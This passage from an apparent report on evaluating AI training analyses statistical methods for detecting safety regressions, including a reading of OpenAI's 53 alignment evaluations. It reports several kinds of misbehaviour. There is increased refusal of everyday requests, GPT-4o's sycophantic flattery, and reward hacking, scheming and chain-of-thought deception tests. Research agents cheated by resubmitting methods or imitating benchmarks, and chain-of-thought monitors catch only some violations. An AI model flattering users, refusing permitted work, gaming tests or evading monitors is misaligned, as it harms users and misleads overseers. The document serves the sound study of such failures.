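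Gringras applied equivalence tests with a 2-point margin to three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. Only four of the 12 comparisons passed. The overall effect of the ReAct scaffold was statistically significant but within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter by that standard. Gringras notes that a fixed margin means different things at different baselines. A fall from 70% to 67% raises failures by a tenth, while a fall from 99% to 96% quadruples them. A developer could instead set a margin on the failure rate, such as allowing failures to rise by no more than half.

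Analysts have to set the margin before seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. If analysts calculate the smallest margin the data would pass after seeing the results, that margin shows only which effects the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports bounds of this kind and treats one of its null results as inconclusive because the data couldn't exclude an effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

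The same paper warns that effects below such a bound can accumulate. Five updates that each lower a score by 2 points would all be within a 3-point margin, but together they would lower it by 10. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the cumulative drop.

### How many questions a test needs

When scores are near 50%, testing two models on separate samples of 1,250 questions each gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 2 points, which is too large for a 3-point margin. Even if training had changed nothing, the confidence interval would lie entirely above −3 points only if the measured change were above +0.9 points, which would happen only about a third of the time.

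For 90% power when nothing has changed, the required number per model is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the pass rate and m the margin, both as proportions. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.03, this is about 5,800.

If both models answer the same questions, the analyst can replace 2p(1 − p) with the share of questions on which one model passes and the other fails:

| Design | Questions needed |
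|---|---|
| Separate samples | 5,800 per model |
| Same questions, models differ on 25% | 2,900 |
| Same questions, models differ on 12% | 1,400 |

The 25% row matches the invented suite, where 625 shared questions give a standard error of 2 points. The developer would need nearly five times as many questions to test each evaluation against a 3-point margin. The 12% figure is the median share of changed answers in Singh's collection. New training may change more answers than compression does, so developers should measure this share on their own models.

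These numbers assume no true change. If the new model is actually 1 point worse, it is only 2 points from the margin, and the number of questions needed rises from 2,900 to about 6,600. Singh's planning formula needs a further correction. For a typical model and a 2-point margin, it gives 1,855 questions, which is supposed to provide 80% power to establish equivalence. That many questions provides 80% power for non-inferiority but only about 60% for equivalence, because an equivalence test has to succeed on both sides. Reaching 80% for equivalence would take about 2,570 questions.

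In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation with only 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Requiring an intervention to pass every critical evaluation makes false reassurance less likely, so the developer does not need to correct for multiple tests. But it also makes a harmless intervention more likely to fail. With four independent critical evaluations at 90% power each, an intervention that changes nothing will pass all four only 66% of the time. This, along with the number of questions, is a good reason to keep the list of critical evaluations short.

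### Shrinkage

The subgroup analysis moves each effect towards the average, an adjustment called shrinkage. Across many similar evaluations, shrinkage usually reduces the average error, because the most extreme measurements tend to be extreme partly by chance.

On the sycophancy-avoidance evaluation, partial pooling changed a measured effect of −8 points to −6.5 when its standard error was 2, but to +5.3 when its standard error was 6. With the larger standard error, the measured effect gets only 5% of the weight and the pooled mean gets the rest. Even after allowing for uncertainty in the pooled mean, the 95% interval for the adjusted effect runs from about +0.4 to +10.1. The analysis would therefore show a significant improvement on an evaluation where the score fell by 8 points.

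That interval treats τ² as known, which it isn't. The data are compatible with any τ from 0 to 11 points, and the adjusted effect would be +6 at τ = 0 and −4.8 at τ = 11. Whether the model shows a regression therefore depends largely on how much the analyst assumes evaluations differ.

Shrinking safety results only towards other safety results is a partial remedy:

| Estimate for avoiding sycophancy | SE 2 | SE 6 |
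|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Shrunk towards the whole suite | −6.5 | +5.3 |
| Shrunk towards the safety evaluations | −7.2 | −1.2 |

Separate priors for capability and safety prevent gains in mathematics from improving the sycophancy estimate. But gains in jailbreak resistance and factual honesty can still improve it, and four evaluations are too few to estimate τ well. An analyst can also use a prior with heavier tails, which shrinks outliers less. Whatever the prior, the developer should report the measured effect and its interval beside the adjusted effect, so that readers can see how much the other evaluations changed the estimate.

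### Rare and severe behaviours

Some behaviours are so harmful that even a rate of one in 1,000 matters, and a test may then record no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of approximately

p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in 300 trials, a failure rate of up to 1% is still plausible. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

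Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs on the benchmark by Li and colleagues. They counted the two versions of each scenario as one trial because the versions are so similar, which leaves 40 trials. With 40 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the violation rate. Li and colleagues report 8.8% because they used an exact calculation that leaves 2.5% in the tail instead of 5%.

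The bound also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the grader catches every failure. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The GPT-5.5 card reports that OpenAI's automated monitor caught 97.6% of serious misbehaviour in a set of 21 labelled transcripts, but only 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. If a monitor catches 69% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.3/n.

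Detecting an increase in a rare behaviour requires even more data. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of responses from each of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work showed misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level. A conventional test would need about 235,000 independent trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

When failures are this rare, a developer can't wait for a statistically significant result. Three severe failures by the new model and none by the baseline on the same prompts give a one-sided p-value of 0.125, and four against none give 0.06. A person should read the transcript of each failure, because it may reveal a cause that the developer can test directly with many similar prompts.

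## A worked reading of OpenAI's 53 alignment evaluations

Like the invented suite, OpenAI's test of beneficial-trait training showed a large average gain, improvements on most evaluations and a few significant declines. But OpenAI did not publish a full table of effects, so readers have to work out from summary figures how much the average hides.

### The training and its results

Jagadeesh and colleagues began with 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (remaining open to correction and shutdown). To create the training conversations, they gave a language model descriptions of one trait and one of 12 domains, such as medicine or engineering, and had it write a difficult but realistic request. In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots for a VIP tour in 50 minutes, but changing them requires a firmware update while most of the robots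 are working. The grading criteria reward a response that avoids the update or limits it to a few robots on their chargers, with a way to reverse it and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

On new conversations of this kind, which tested seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline scored 0.406. The 53 other evaluations are a harder test because they use different tasks, formats and graders. The table shows results for the full suite and two parts of it, and includes a second model whose beneficial-trait data came only from health conversations. Statistical significance was determined after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

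| Training data and evaluations | Number | Improved | Mean change (points) | Significant gains | Significant regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, full suite | 53 | 44 | +9.1 | 30 | 3 |
| All domains, health and mental health | 10 | 9 | not given | 7 | 0 |
| All domains, tests built from real user traffic | 16 | 14 | +3.6 | not given | not given |
| Health only, non-health evaluations | 19 | 17 | +11.3 | 14 | 1 |

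### What the counts establish

If the training had no effect and the evaluations were independent, the chance of improvement on 44 or more of the 53 would be less than one in a million. The evaluations are not independent, but the trained model was clearly better on most of them.

Of the 53 evaluations, 33 had significant results. Of the other 20, 14 showed gains and six did not. Without confidence intervals, a reader can't tell which of these 20 results rule out a sizeable decline.

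At least one of the three regressions is probably a real difference between these two models rather than noise. With 33 significant results out of 53, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at the 5% level is about p = 0.031. If the training had no real effect on any of the 23 evaluations without a significant gain, and those evaluations were independent, noise would produce an average of 0.4 significant declines among them, and three or more only about 0.5% of the time.

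Whether the training method caused it is less certain. The study's error bars reflect only the sampling of test items, and Jagadeesh and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. If variation between runs raised a standard error from 2 points to 3.5, as in the earlier example, a decline just large enough to be significant in their analysis would be only 1.2 standard errors below zero. The same applies to the weakest of the 30 gains.

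### What the mean leaves out

The published numbers include the unweighted mean and the counts, but not a confidence interval for the mean or a precision-weighted pooled effect. Calculating I², τ or a prediction interval would also require the effect and standard error for each evaluation.

If the measured effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 9.1 and nine of the 53 are at or below zero, their standard deviation is roughly 9.5 points. With typical standard errors of 2 points, τ would be about 9.3, I² about 96%, and the prediction interval about −10 to +28. With standard errors of 5 points, τ would be about 8.1 and I² about 72%. These figures show only that wide disagreement between the evaluations is plausible. Scores have upper and lower limits, so the effects may be far from normally distributed.

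The study does provide intervals for four capability evaluations outside the suite:

| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained model | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
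| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

A DerSimonian–Laird analysis of these intervals gives a pooled gain of 5.0 points, an I² of 46%, a τ of 1.5 points and a prediction interval from about −1 to +11 points. Four evaluations are too few to estimate τ well, but the calculation takes minutes once the intervals are available.

Jagadeesh and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no evidence of capability degradation. However, the interval for instruction following includes a decline of 3.5 points, about a fifth of the baseline score. That evaluation would fail a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, although the other three would pass.

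### Three regressions without names

The text, tables and captions of Jagadeesh and colleagues' paper don't identify the three evaluations that regressed. Judging by the panel titles in the full text, the chart of the main results covers 21 evaluations besides those of the trained traits, so at least 32 of the 53 don't appear in it. The team's companion post on OpenAI's alignment blog doesn't mention the regressions.

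None of the ten health and mental-health evaluations regressed significantly, and the paper names seven outside benchmarks as improved: DeceptionBench, MASK, School of Reward Hacks, a variant of EvilGenie, PropensityBench, Machiavelli and AgentHarm. If the ten health evaluations are all among the 53, as they appear to be, at most 36 evaluations could have regressed significantly.

The mean is also a poor guide to the size of the declines. If each of the three evaluations had fallen by 3 points, the other 50 would have gained an average of 9.8. If each had fallen by 20, the others would have gained 10.8. The overall mean is +9.1 in both cases, but a developer might accept the first model and reject the second. That decision would also depend on whether the three evaluations measured, for example, sabotage or unnecessary requests for clarification.

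### Smaller gains on real user traffic

Sixteen of the evaluations use prompts from OpenAI's production data, processed to protect users' privacy. Jagadeesh and colleagues report these separately to address evaluation awareness: a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use, and realistic prompts make tests harder to recognise. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16, so its advantage does not depend entirely on artificial test questions.

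The average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 points, however. The paper does not give a figure for the other 37, but it follows from the two published means:

(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 = +11.5

By this calculation, the gain on production data was less than a third of the gain on the other evaluations. The win rates don't show this difference, since they were 88% for the production evaluations and 81% for the rest (30 of 37).

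This is a subgroup comparison without a standard error, so it can't show that evaluation awareness inflated the other results. The production evaluations may measure different behaviours, or the baseline may already have done well on them, leaving less room to improve. Still, 3.6 is a more reasonable starting point than 9.1 for estimating how much ordinary users would benefit.

Fixed tests of either kind cover only risks the developer already knows about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents them as one of three approaches. The other two are monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for new failures.

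### How much of the gain comes from refusals

The trained model's refusal rate on the alignment evaluations was 23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In representative everyday conversations, it was 2.7%, compared with 1.5%, or 12 more refusals per 1,000 conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this a meaningful relative increase. They note that many alignment evaluations contain requests that a model should refuse, but they don't report how many of the additional everyday refusals were justified.

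To test whether refusals explain the gains, they compared the two models only on items both had answered. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean gain of 11 points across the 20. But seven of the 20 test traits the model was trained on and are not part of the suite of 53. Those seven improved by an average of 20 points, and the other 13 by an average of 6. Fourteen of the gains were significant. If those include all seven trait evaluations, as seems likely, only seven of the other 13 evaluations improved significantly.

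These are eight of the 13:

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained model | Change on items both answered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +12.6 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +7.2 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +1.6 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.2 |
| Chain-of-thought deception | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.3 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +7.8 |
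| Disallowed mental-health responses | 2.4% | 3.3% | +8.9 |
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +21.8 |

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The trained model did no better than the baseline on chain-of-thought deception when both answered.

Comparing the models on the same items still leaves some selection, because a model may answer an item well on one attempt and badly on another. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of answering any of 100 prompts honestly. One then learns to refuse in 20 of the 40 cases where it would have been dishonest, which leaves it with 80 answers, 60 of them honest, for a score of 75%. The other model still averages 60% on those 80 prompts, so the comparison shows a 15-point gain, although the first model has only replaced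 dishonest answers with refusals.

This kind of selection could explain the entire gain on emotional reliance, where the trained model refused 40% of the prompts. It can't explain the gains in coding, where refusals became rarer, or in disallowed mental-health responses, where they rose by less than a percentage point. The training therefore improved some answers. Refusal results are available for at most 13 of the 53 evaluations, so the contribution of refusals to the other 40 or more is unknown.

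### Controls for other explanations

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the model had only learned the subjects the evaluations cover. They trained one model with no health or science conversations in its beneficial-trait data, and it still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including tests that use grading criteria written by doctors.

Another model, whose beneficial-trait data came only from health conversations, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score rose from 13.6% to 40.0% for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks, and from 59.5% to 66.3% for avoiding chain-of-thought deception. A gain of 3.7 points on a general misalignment test was not significant (p = 0.27). The median gain was 12.6 points, slightly above the mean of 11.3, so the average does not depend on a few exceptional results. The health-only model's gains are the study's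 strongest evidence that the training affects something more general than subject knowledge. The model also had one significant regression, again unnamed in the paper.

A further control used the same conversations as the original experiment but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the original training significantly improved seven of them. This suggests that the gains came from what the graders rewarded, not from the conversations. However, none of the ten evaluations tested reward hacking, where the original training produced some of its largest gains.

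The helpfulness control also makes it less likely that the beneficial-trait models all look good only because the baseline happened to turn out badly. The helpfulness model came from a separate training run and scored about the same as the baseline on those ten evaluations.

The team also checked whether the trained model had become better at hiding misbehaviour. A second model read its chain of thought and tried to detect violations. Their measure of monitorability is

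monitorability = share of violations detected × share of acceptable behaviour correctly cleared

Monitorability rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the anti-scheming evaluation, which tests for pursuit of hidden aims. It also rose for deceptive tool use (0.858 to 0.888) and coding (0.513 to 0.561), so the training did not make violations harder to detect in these tests.

The misalignment rates from the same tests are harder to interpret. On anti-scheming, misalignment fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, although the two models scored almost the same on items both had answered. On the coding tasks, the rates were similar, at 49.7% and 47.3%, although the gain on answered items was 21.8 points. The analyses must measure success differently, at least for coding, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The apparent size of an effect therefore depends on the scoring as well as the training.

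Finally, the team tried to undo the good behaviour. When they instructed the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell by 25 points and the trained model's by 12. An instruction to give careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. After further training on harmful medical advice, the trained model's scores also fell less than a comparison model's, with the difference averaging 26 points on three alignment evaluations outside health. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might provide the same protection.

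### Does alignment have a common factor?

The case for averaging the evaluations would be stronger if they all reflected one underlying quality. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for one by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The mean correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107, above the −0.019 to 0.029 expected by chance. The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 28.2% of that variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8% in randomly shuffled data.

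Even a weak correlation can make an average reliable if it covers enough evaluations. A standard formula for the reliability of an average of k tests with mean correlation ρ gives

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = (33 × 0.107) / (1 + 32 × 0.107) ≈ 0.80

An average over these 33 evaluations could therefore rank models fairly consistently. But if one common factor explained all the correlations equally, it would account for only about 11% of the variation on a typical evaluation. The remaining 89% would be specific to that evaluation or due to noise, so a developer could know a model's overall alignment score quite precisely and still know very little about its sycophancy.

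The team's prediction test supports this. They calculated the first component without one evaluation, then used it to predict how the models would rank on that evaluation. The average correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.288. When they removed the part of each score that general capability could explain, that average fell to 0.165, and the mean correlation between evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063. General capability therefore explains some of the common factor. All 13 models also come from one company, which may have improved several behaviours together from one generation to the next.

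The correlations are also uneven. The beneficial-trait score correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with DeceptionBench, but its average correlation with the alignment evaluations was 0.25. Two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly with each other. The first component is associated mainly with deception, factual accuracy, health advice and sycophancy. This supports a combined honesty score more than it supports a single alignment score.

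The common factor makes it plausible that training a few traits would improve many behaviours, and the average gain of +9.1 is good evidence that it did. But the common factor does not justify using that average to decide whether a model is safe, because much of what each evaluation measures is not shared with the others.

### Replication and reception

OpenAI has not released its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) attempted a replication with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved on the traits in new domains and on alignment benchmarks, and it became harder to steer with harmful instructions. The results were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough, or that these models had less room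 to improve. They have published their code, data and trained models, so other researchers can calculate the effect on each evaluation, which isn't possible with OpenAI's summary figures.

Jagadeesh and colleagues disclosed the three regressions in half a sentence of their paper's results section. The abstract mentions only improvement on over 80% of the benchmarks, and the discussion of limitations covers the additional refusals but not the regressions. The companion post repeats the count of 44 out of 53 and mentions neither the refusals nor the regressions.

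Two press articles also reported the gains without the regressions. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* states twice that 44 of the 53 evaluations improved, but does not mention the refusals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), on a large Chinese news site, adds the average gain of 9.1 points and explains that the trained model refuses more often. Readers of either article could work out that nine evaluations had not improved, but not that three had become significantly worse.

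## Reporting a training result so that regressions stay visible

A developer with results like OpenAI's has to decide whether to keep the new training and what to tell readers about it. If it bases the first decision on the average score alone, it has little reason to publish anything else.

### Four decision rules

The table applies four rules to the invented suite. The harm-weighted average counts each safety result three times. Under the gate, the developer must rule out a decline of more than 2 points on each of the four safety evaluations before considering the average. This is the same margin drawn in the earlier forest plot.

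| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +6 | Accept |
| Harm-weighted average | +4.5 | Accept |
| Worst result | −8 | Reject |
| Gate, then average | Sycophancy fails | Reject |

Weighting evaluations by harm has a limited effect on the average. However heavily the developer weights safety as a whole, the average can't fall below +3, the mean of the four safety results. To bring it to zero, the developer would have to weight sycophancy alone seven times as heavily as each of the other evaluations. Critics could call any such weight arbitrary, but they could say the same of the equal weights in a plain average. The developer can help readers by publishing the break-even weight, here seven. Readers who think a point of sycophancy matters more than seven times as much as a point on each of the other evaluations will then know to reject the model.

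The worst result can't be offset by gains, but it is very sensitive to noise. With standard errors of 2 points, training that changed nothing would produce a worst result averaging about −2.8 points across eight evaluations and −4.5 across 53. A rule that rejected every model with a measured decline of more than 3 points would reject an unchanged model 42% of the time with eight evaluations and 97% of the time with 53, which penalises developers for testing more. Comparing the worst decline with what noise would produce, as Kübler and colleagues do in their max-drop test, removes most of this problem. However, a model with no gains or losses would still rank above one with seven large gains and one tiny loss.

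The invented model fails the gate because the whole interval for sycophancy, −11.9 to −4.1, lies below −2. A model would also fail if one critical score truly fell by 2.5 points, even if the other three rose by 20. That loss is small, but if the developer chose the margin carefully, it is not trivial by the developer's own standard. A developer who wants to release the model anyway can publish an exception that gives the reasons and names the person responsible.

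Noise is a greater difficulty. With standard errors of 2 points, the results of harmless training would rule out a 2-point decline on any one evaluation only 17% of the time, and almost never on all four. Raising the 17% to 90% would take about 6,600 questions per evaluation, if the two models differ on a quarter of them. The gate therefore needs a third outcome, "undecided", after which the developer tests both models on more questions. Harmless training would then fail outright on a given evaluation less than 0.2% of the time.

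The gate is the best of the four rules for release decisions, but a plain average is adequate for a researcher who wants to know whether the effects of training generalise. However, the gate's usefulness depends on which evaluations the developer lists as critical. If the developer had listed only jailbreak resistance and factual honesty, the invented model would have passed with an average of +6.

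### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, none of the evaluations that could block a launch measured sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

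Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the deployment process.

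The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledges. Users may have liked the model partly because it was too agreeable. A developer who included such a test in an average would count the regression as a gain.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and to block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative or A/B tests looked good. It also said it would describe known limitations when announcing smaller updates.

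Testers' impressions are noisy too. In this case, some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. A developer who stopped every launch over vague unease would release very little, but a vague concern can still be a reason to write a few hundred test questions before launch, which takes much less work than withdrawing a model afterwards.

### Harms in medical trials

Medical researchers also have to report treatments that help on the main measure and cause harm on another. CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist of what the report of a randomized trial should contain. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, revised 13 of its items to cover harms as well as benefits and added three new ones. Several of the requirements have a direct equivalent in AI evaluation:

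| Requirement for a medical trial | Equivalent for a training result |
|---|---|
| Define the harms to be measured in advance, including how and when | Name the critical evaluations, graders and margins before training |
| Include harms in the abstract | State regressions beside the average gain |
| Give each outcome's result and its precision | Publish every effect with its interval |
| Give both absolute and relative effects | Report the change in points and the change in the failure rate |
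| Explain omitted outcomes and say where the data are | List evaluations that the developer ran but left out |
| Report harms that never occurred | Report tests without failures, with the number of trials |

One of their examples is a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, which reported 17 harms separately. Injection-site reactions occurred in 86 of 4,717 patients on the drug and 29 of 4,715 on placebo. The relative risk was almost three, but the absolute increase was only 1.2 percentage points, and a reader needs both figures to judge how much the difference matters. The list also includes thyroid cancer, with no cases in either group. Without that entry, a reader could not tell whether the investigators had found no cases or had not looked.

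Junqueira and colleagues also warn that investigators can obscure an important harm by combining it with a lesser one, such as bleeding with bruising or migraine with headache. They advise against reporting only harms above some threshold, such as those that affect at least 5% of participants. They discourage the word "safe" because readers may take it to mean that a treatment causes no harm, when investigators mean only that they think its benefits outweigh its harms.

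Harms that nobody anticipated need a different method. Trial investigators can ask patients an open question, such as whether they have noticed anything abnormal since the last visit. Under the guidance, they should also report how they collected and selected the answers. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar role in the GPT-4o launch. Checks can also end too early to catch a harm. Heparin can cause a dangerous clotting disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment begins, but investigators in one trial checked for it only on days 1 to 5. A sycophancy test with a single question and answer could similarly miss behaviour that develops over a long conversation.

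OpenAI's paper on beneficial-trait training doesn't meet several of these requirements. For example, it reports three regressions without naming them. If a medical paper didn't name the harms it found, doctors couldn't decide which patients should avoid the drug.

In medicine, a checklist for reporting harms has not been enough. Junqueira and colleagues reviewed studies covering 522 trials and found that compliance with the items in the 2004 harms checklist ranged from 9% to 69%, and that reporting had improved only slightly since its publication. They also cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials omitted more than half of the deaths and suicides. One problem was that the harms checklist was a separate extension, which few journals endorsed. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since moved several harms items into the main 30-item checklist.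 This may help, because trials in journals that endorse the main checklist report most of its items more completely, although Hopewell and colleagues note that nobody has proved that endorsement is the cause.

### Repeated testing and training on the test

AI developers can retest much more easily than medical researchers, so an inconclusive result on a critical evaluation is harder to excuse, unless the behaviour is very rare or the uncertainty comes from the training itself. But repeated testing gives developers more chances to select a lucky result. They can also train a model on the tests, which medical researchers can't do with a drug. For example, adding hundreds of examples that resemble a sycophancy evaluation may raise a model's score without changing how it treats ordinary users.

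Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied AI agents that search for new training methods. They gave each team of agents one fault to reduce in a small model, such as sycophancy, deception or reward hacking. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five target benchmarks, whose test questions they could not see. A held-out benchmark, which the agents did not know about, showed whether an improvement extended beyond the targets. The model also had to pass three capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

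For each target benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 34%, but the geometric mean is 17%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so the invented suite would score zero because of its sycophancy result. Like the worst result, this score is sensitive to noise, since a tiny measured decline on one benchmark reduces it to zero. It also treats a decline of 1 point and one of 50 points alike, so a report still needs the closed fraction for each benchmark.

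The capability gate was much more lenient. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the baseline's interval. If each score had a standard error of 2 points, the intervals would separate only after a measured decline of about 7.8 points. Smaller tests have wider intervals, so they would allow even larger declines. A non-inferiority test would instead have required evidence that any harm was small.

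On all ten faults, the method with the best target score also beat the baseline on the held-out benchmark. When agents worked on a single target benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to choose methods for further testing, so those results were no longer an independent check on the chosen methods. For an independent check, they used Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in multi-turn conversations. The chosen methods outperformed the baseline on almost every fault and conversation length. The researchers acknowledge that each team's best target score is the best of about 150 attempts and is therefore biased upwards.

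Of 1,601 agent runs, 2.4% were excluded for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through noise, and others created training data that imitated a benchmark. Human developers under pressure could do the same, so a report should state how many versions the developer tested.

In these experiments, the score and the gate covered one fault and general capability but not the other nine, so a method that reduced deception but increased sycophancy could have passed. In a separate experiment on two larger models, agents worked on all ten faults together and reduced them. That design is closer to what a developer needs before a release.

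### What a system card discloses

A system card is a developer's description of a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes tests on a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details, had the new model write the last reply, and used automatic labelling to estimate how often such replies would break its rules. For harassment, the estimate was about one reply in 2,100. OpenAI says it uses these evaluations mainly to check for regressions, and that it would investigate further if it saw a more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories. That passage doesn't give a margin for "substantial", so an outsider can't tell what result would have counted against the model.

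The card does name several declines. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than its predecessor at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the output of function calls, though it was better at resisting them in email. On HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations, it scored 62.6%, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.2. The score fell from 42.0% to 40.1% on the hard version but rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on a version based on criteria that doctors agree on. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.4 asks users for much less background information. This makes its answers more precise when it already has enough context and weaker when something may be missing. A patient who leaves out an important symptom could be worse off, and readers couldn't see that from the three HealthBench scores.

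The most detailed breakdown covers how monitorable the model's chain of thought is. GPT-5.4 did somewhat worse than GPT-5 and slightly better than GPT-5.2 on average across the suite. OpenAI then split the average by type of test and found substantial declines in two groups, Memory and Agentic Misalignment, and an improvement on impossible tasks. The Agentic Misalignment decline came entirely from one of the group's three tests, Anti-Scheming.

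OpenAI read samples of the transcripts and concluded that faulty measurement probably explains much of both declines. In some Anti-Scheming cases, for example, the monitor flagged behaviour as suspicious when the grader was looking for a narrower kind of failure. The company plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has improved them. Its explanation is plausible, and a test with a known fault can mislead readers. But people check tests more carefully when the results are unwelcome, and without these tests, readers of the next card can't see whether the declines continued. OpenAI could instead keep publishing the old scores with a warning and run the repaired tests on both the old and new models.

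It did something similar with jailbreaks. Before the launch, it replaced its benchmark with a harder one and ran the new one on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as well as GPT-5.4, so the versions could still be compared.

### Official guidance

Governments have so far given developers little specific advice on reporting regressions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as voluntary and mainly meant for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It also says that assessments of high-stakes risks may focus on the best or worst behaviour. With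 item-level results, outsiders could calculate how training changed the score on each evaluation and see which items the model newly fails or newly passes.

The Princeton researchers want the guidance to go further, and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity. They argue that a mean and standard error can hide how severe the failures are, since an average counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database as one failure each. In their study of 14 models, accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only marginally, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

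An average over users can hide a regression just as an average over evaluations can. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and other civil-society groups ask for separate results by protected characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, when AI systems are used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. When NFHA tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different houses depending on their race, its staff found made-up answers and faulty prompts in the raw data that automatic scoring had missed. Separate results for each group require more data, however, and when there are many small groups, some will appear to have regressed by chance.

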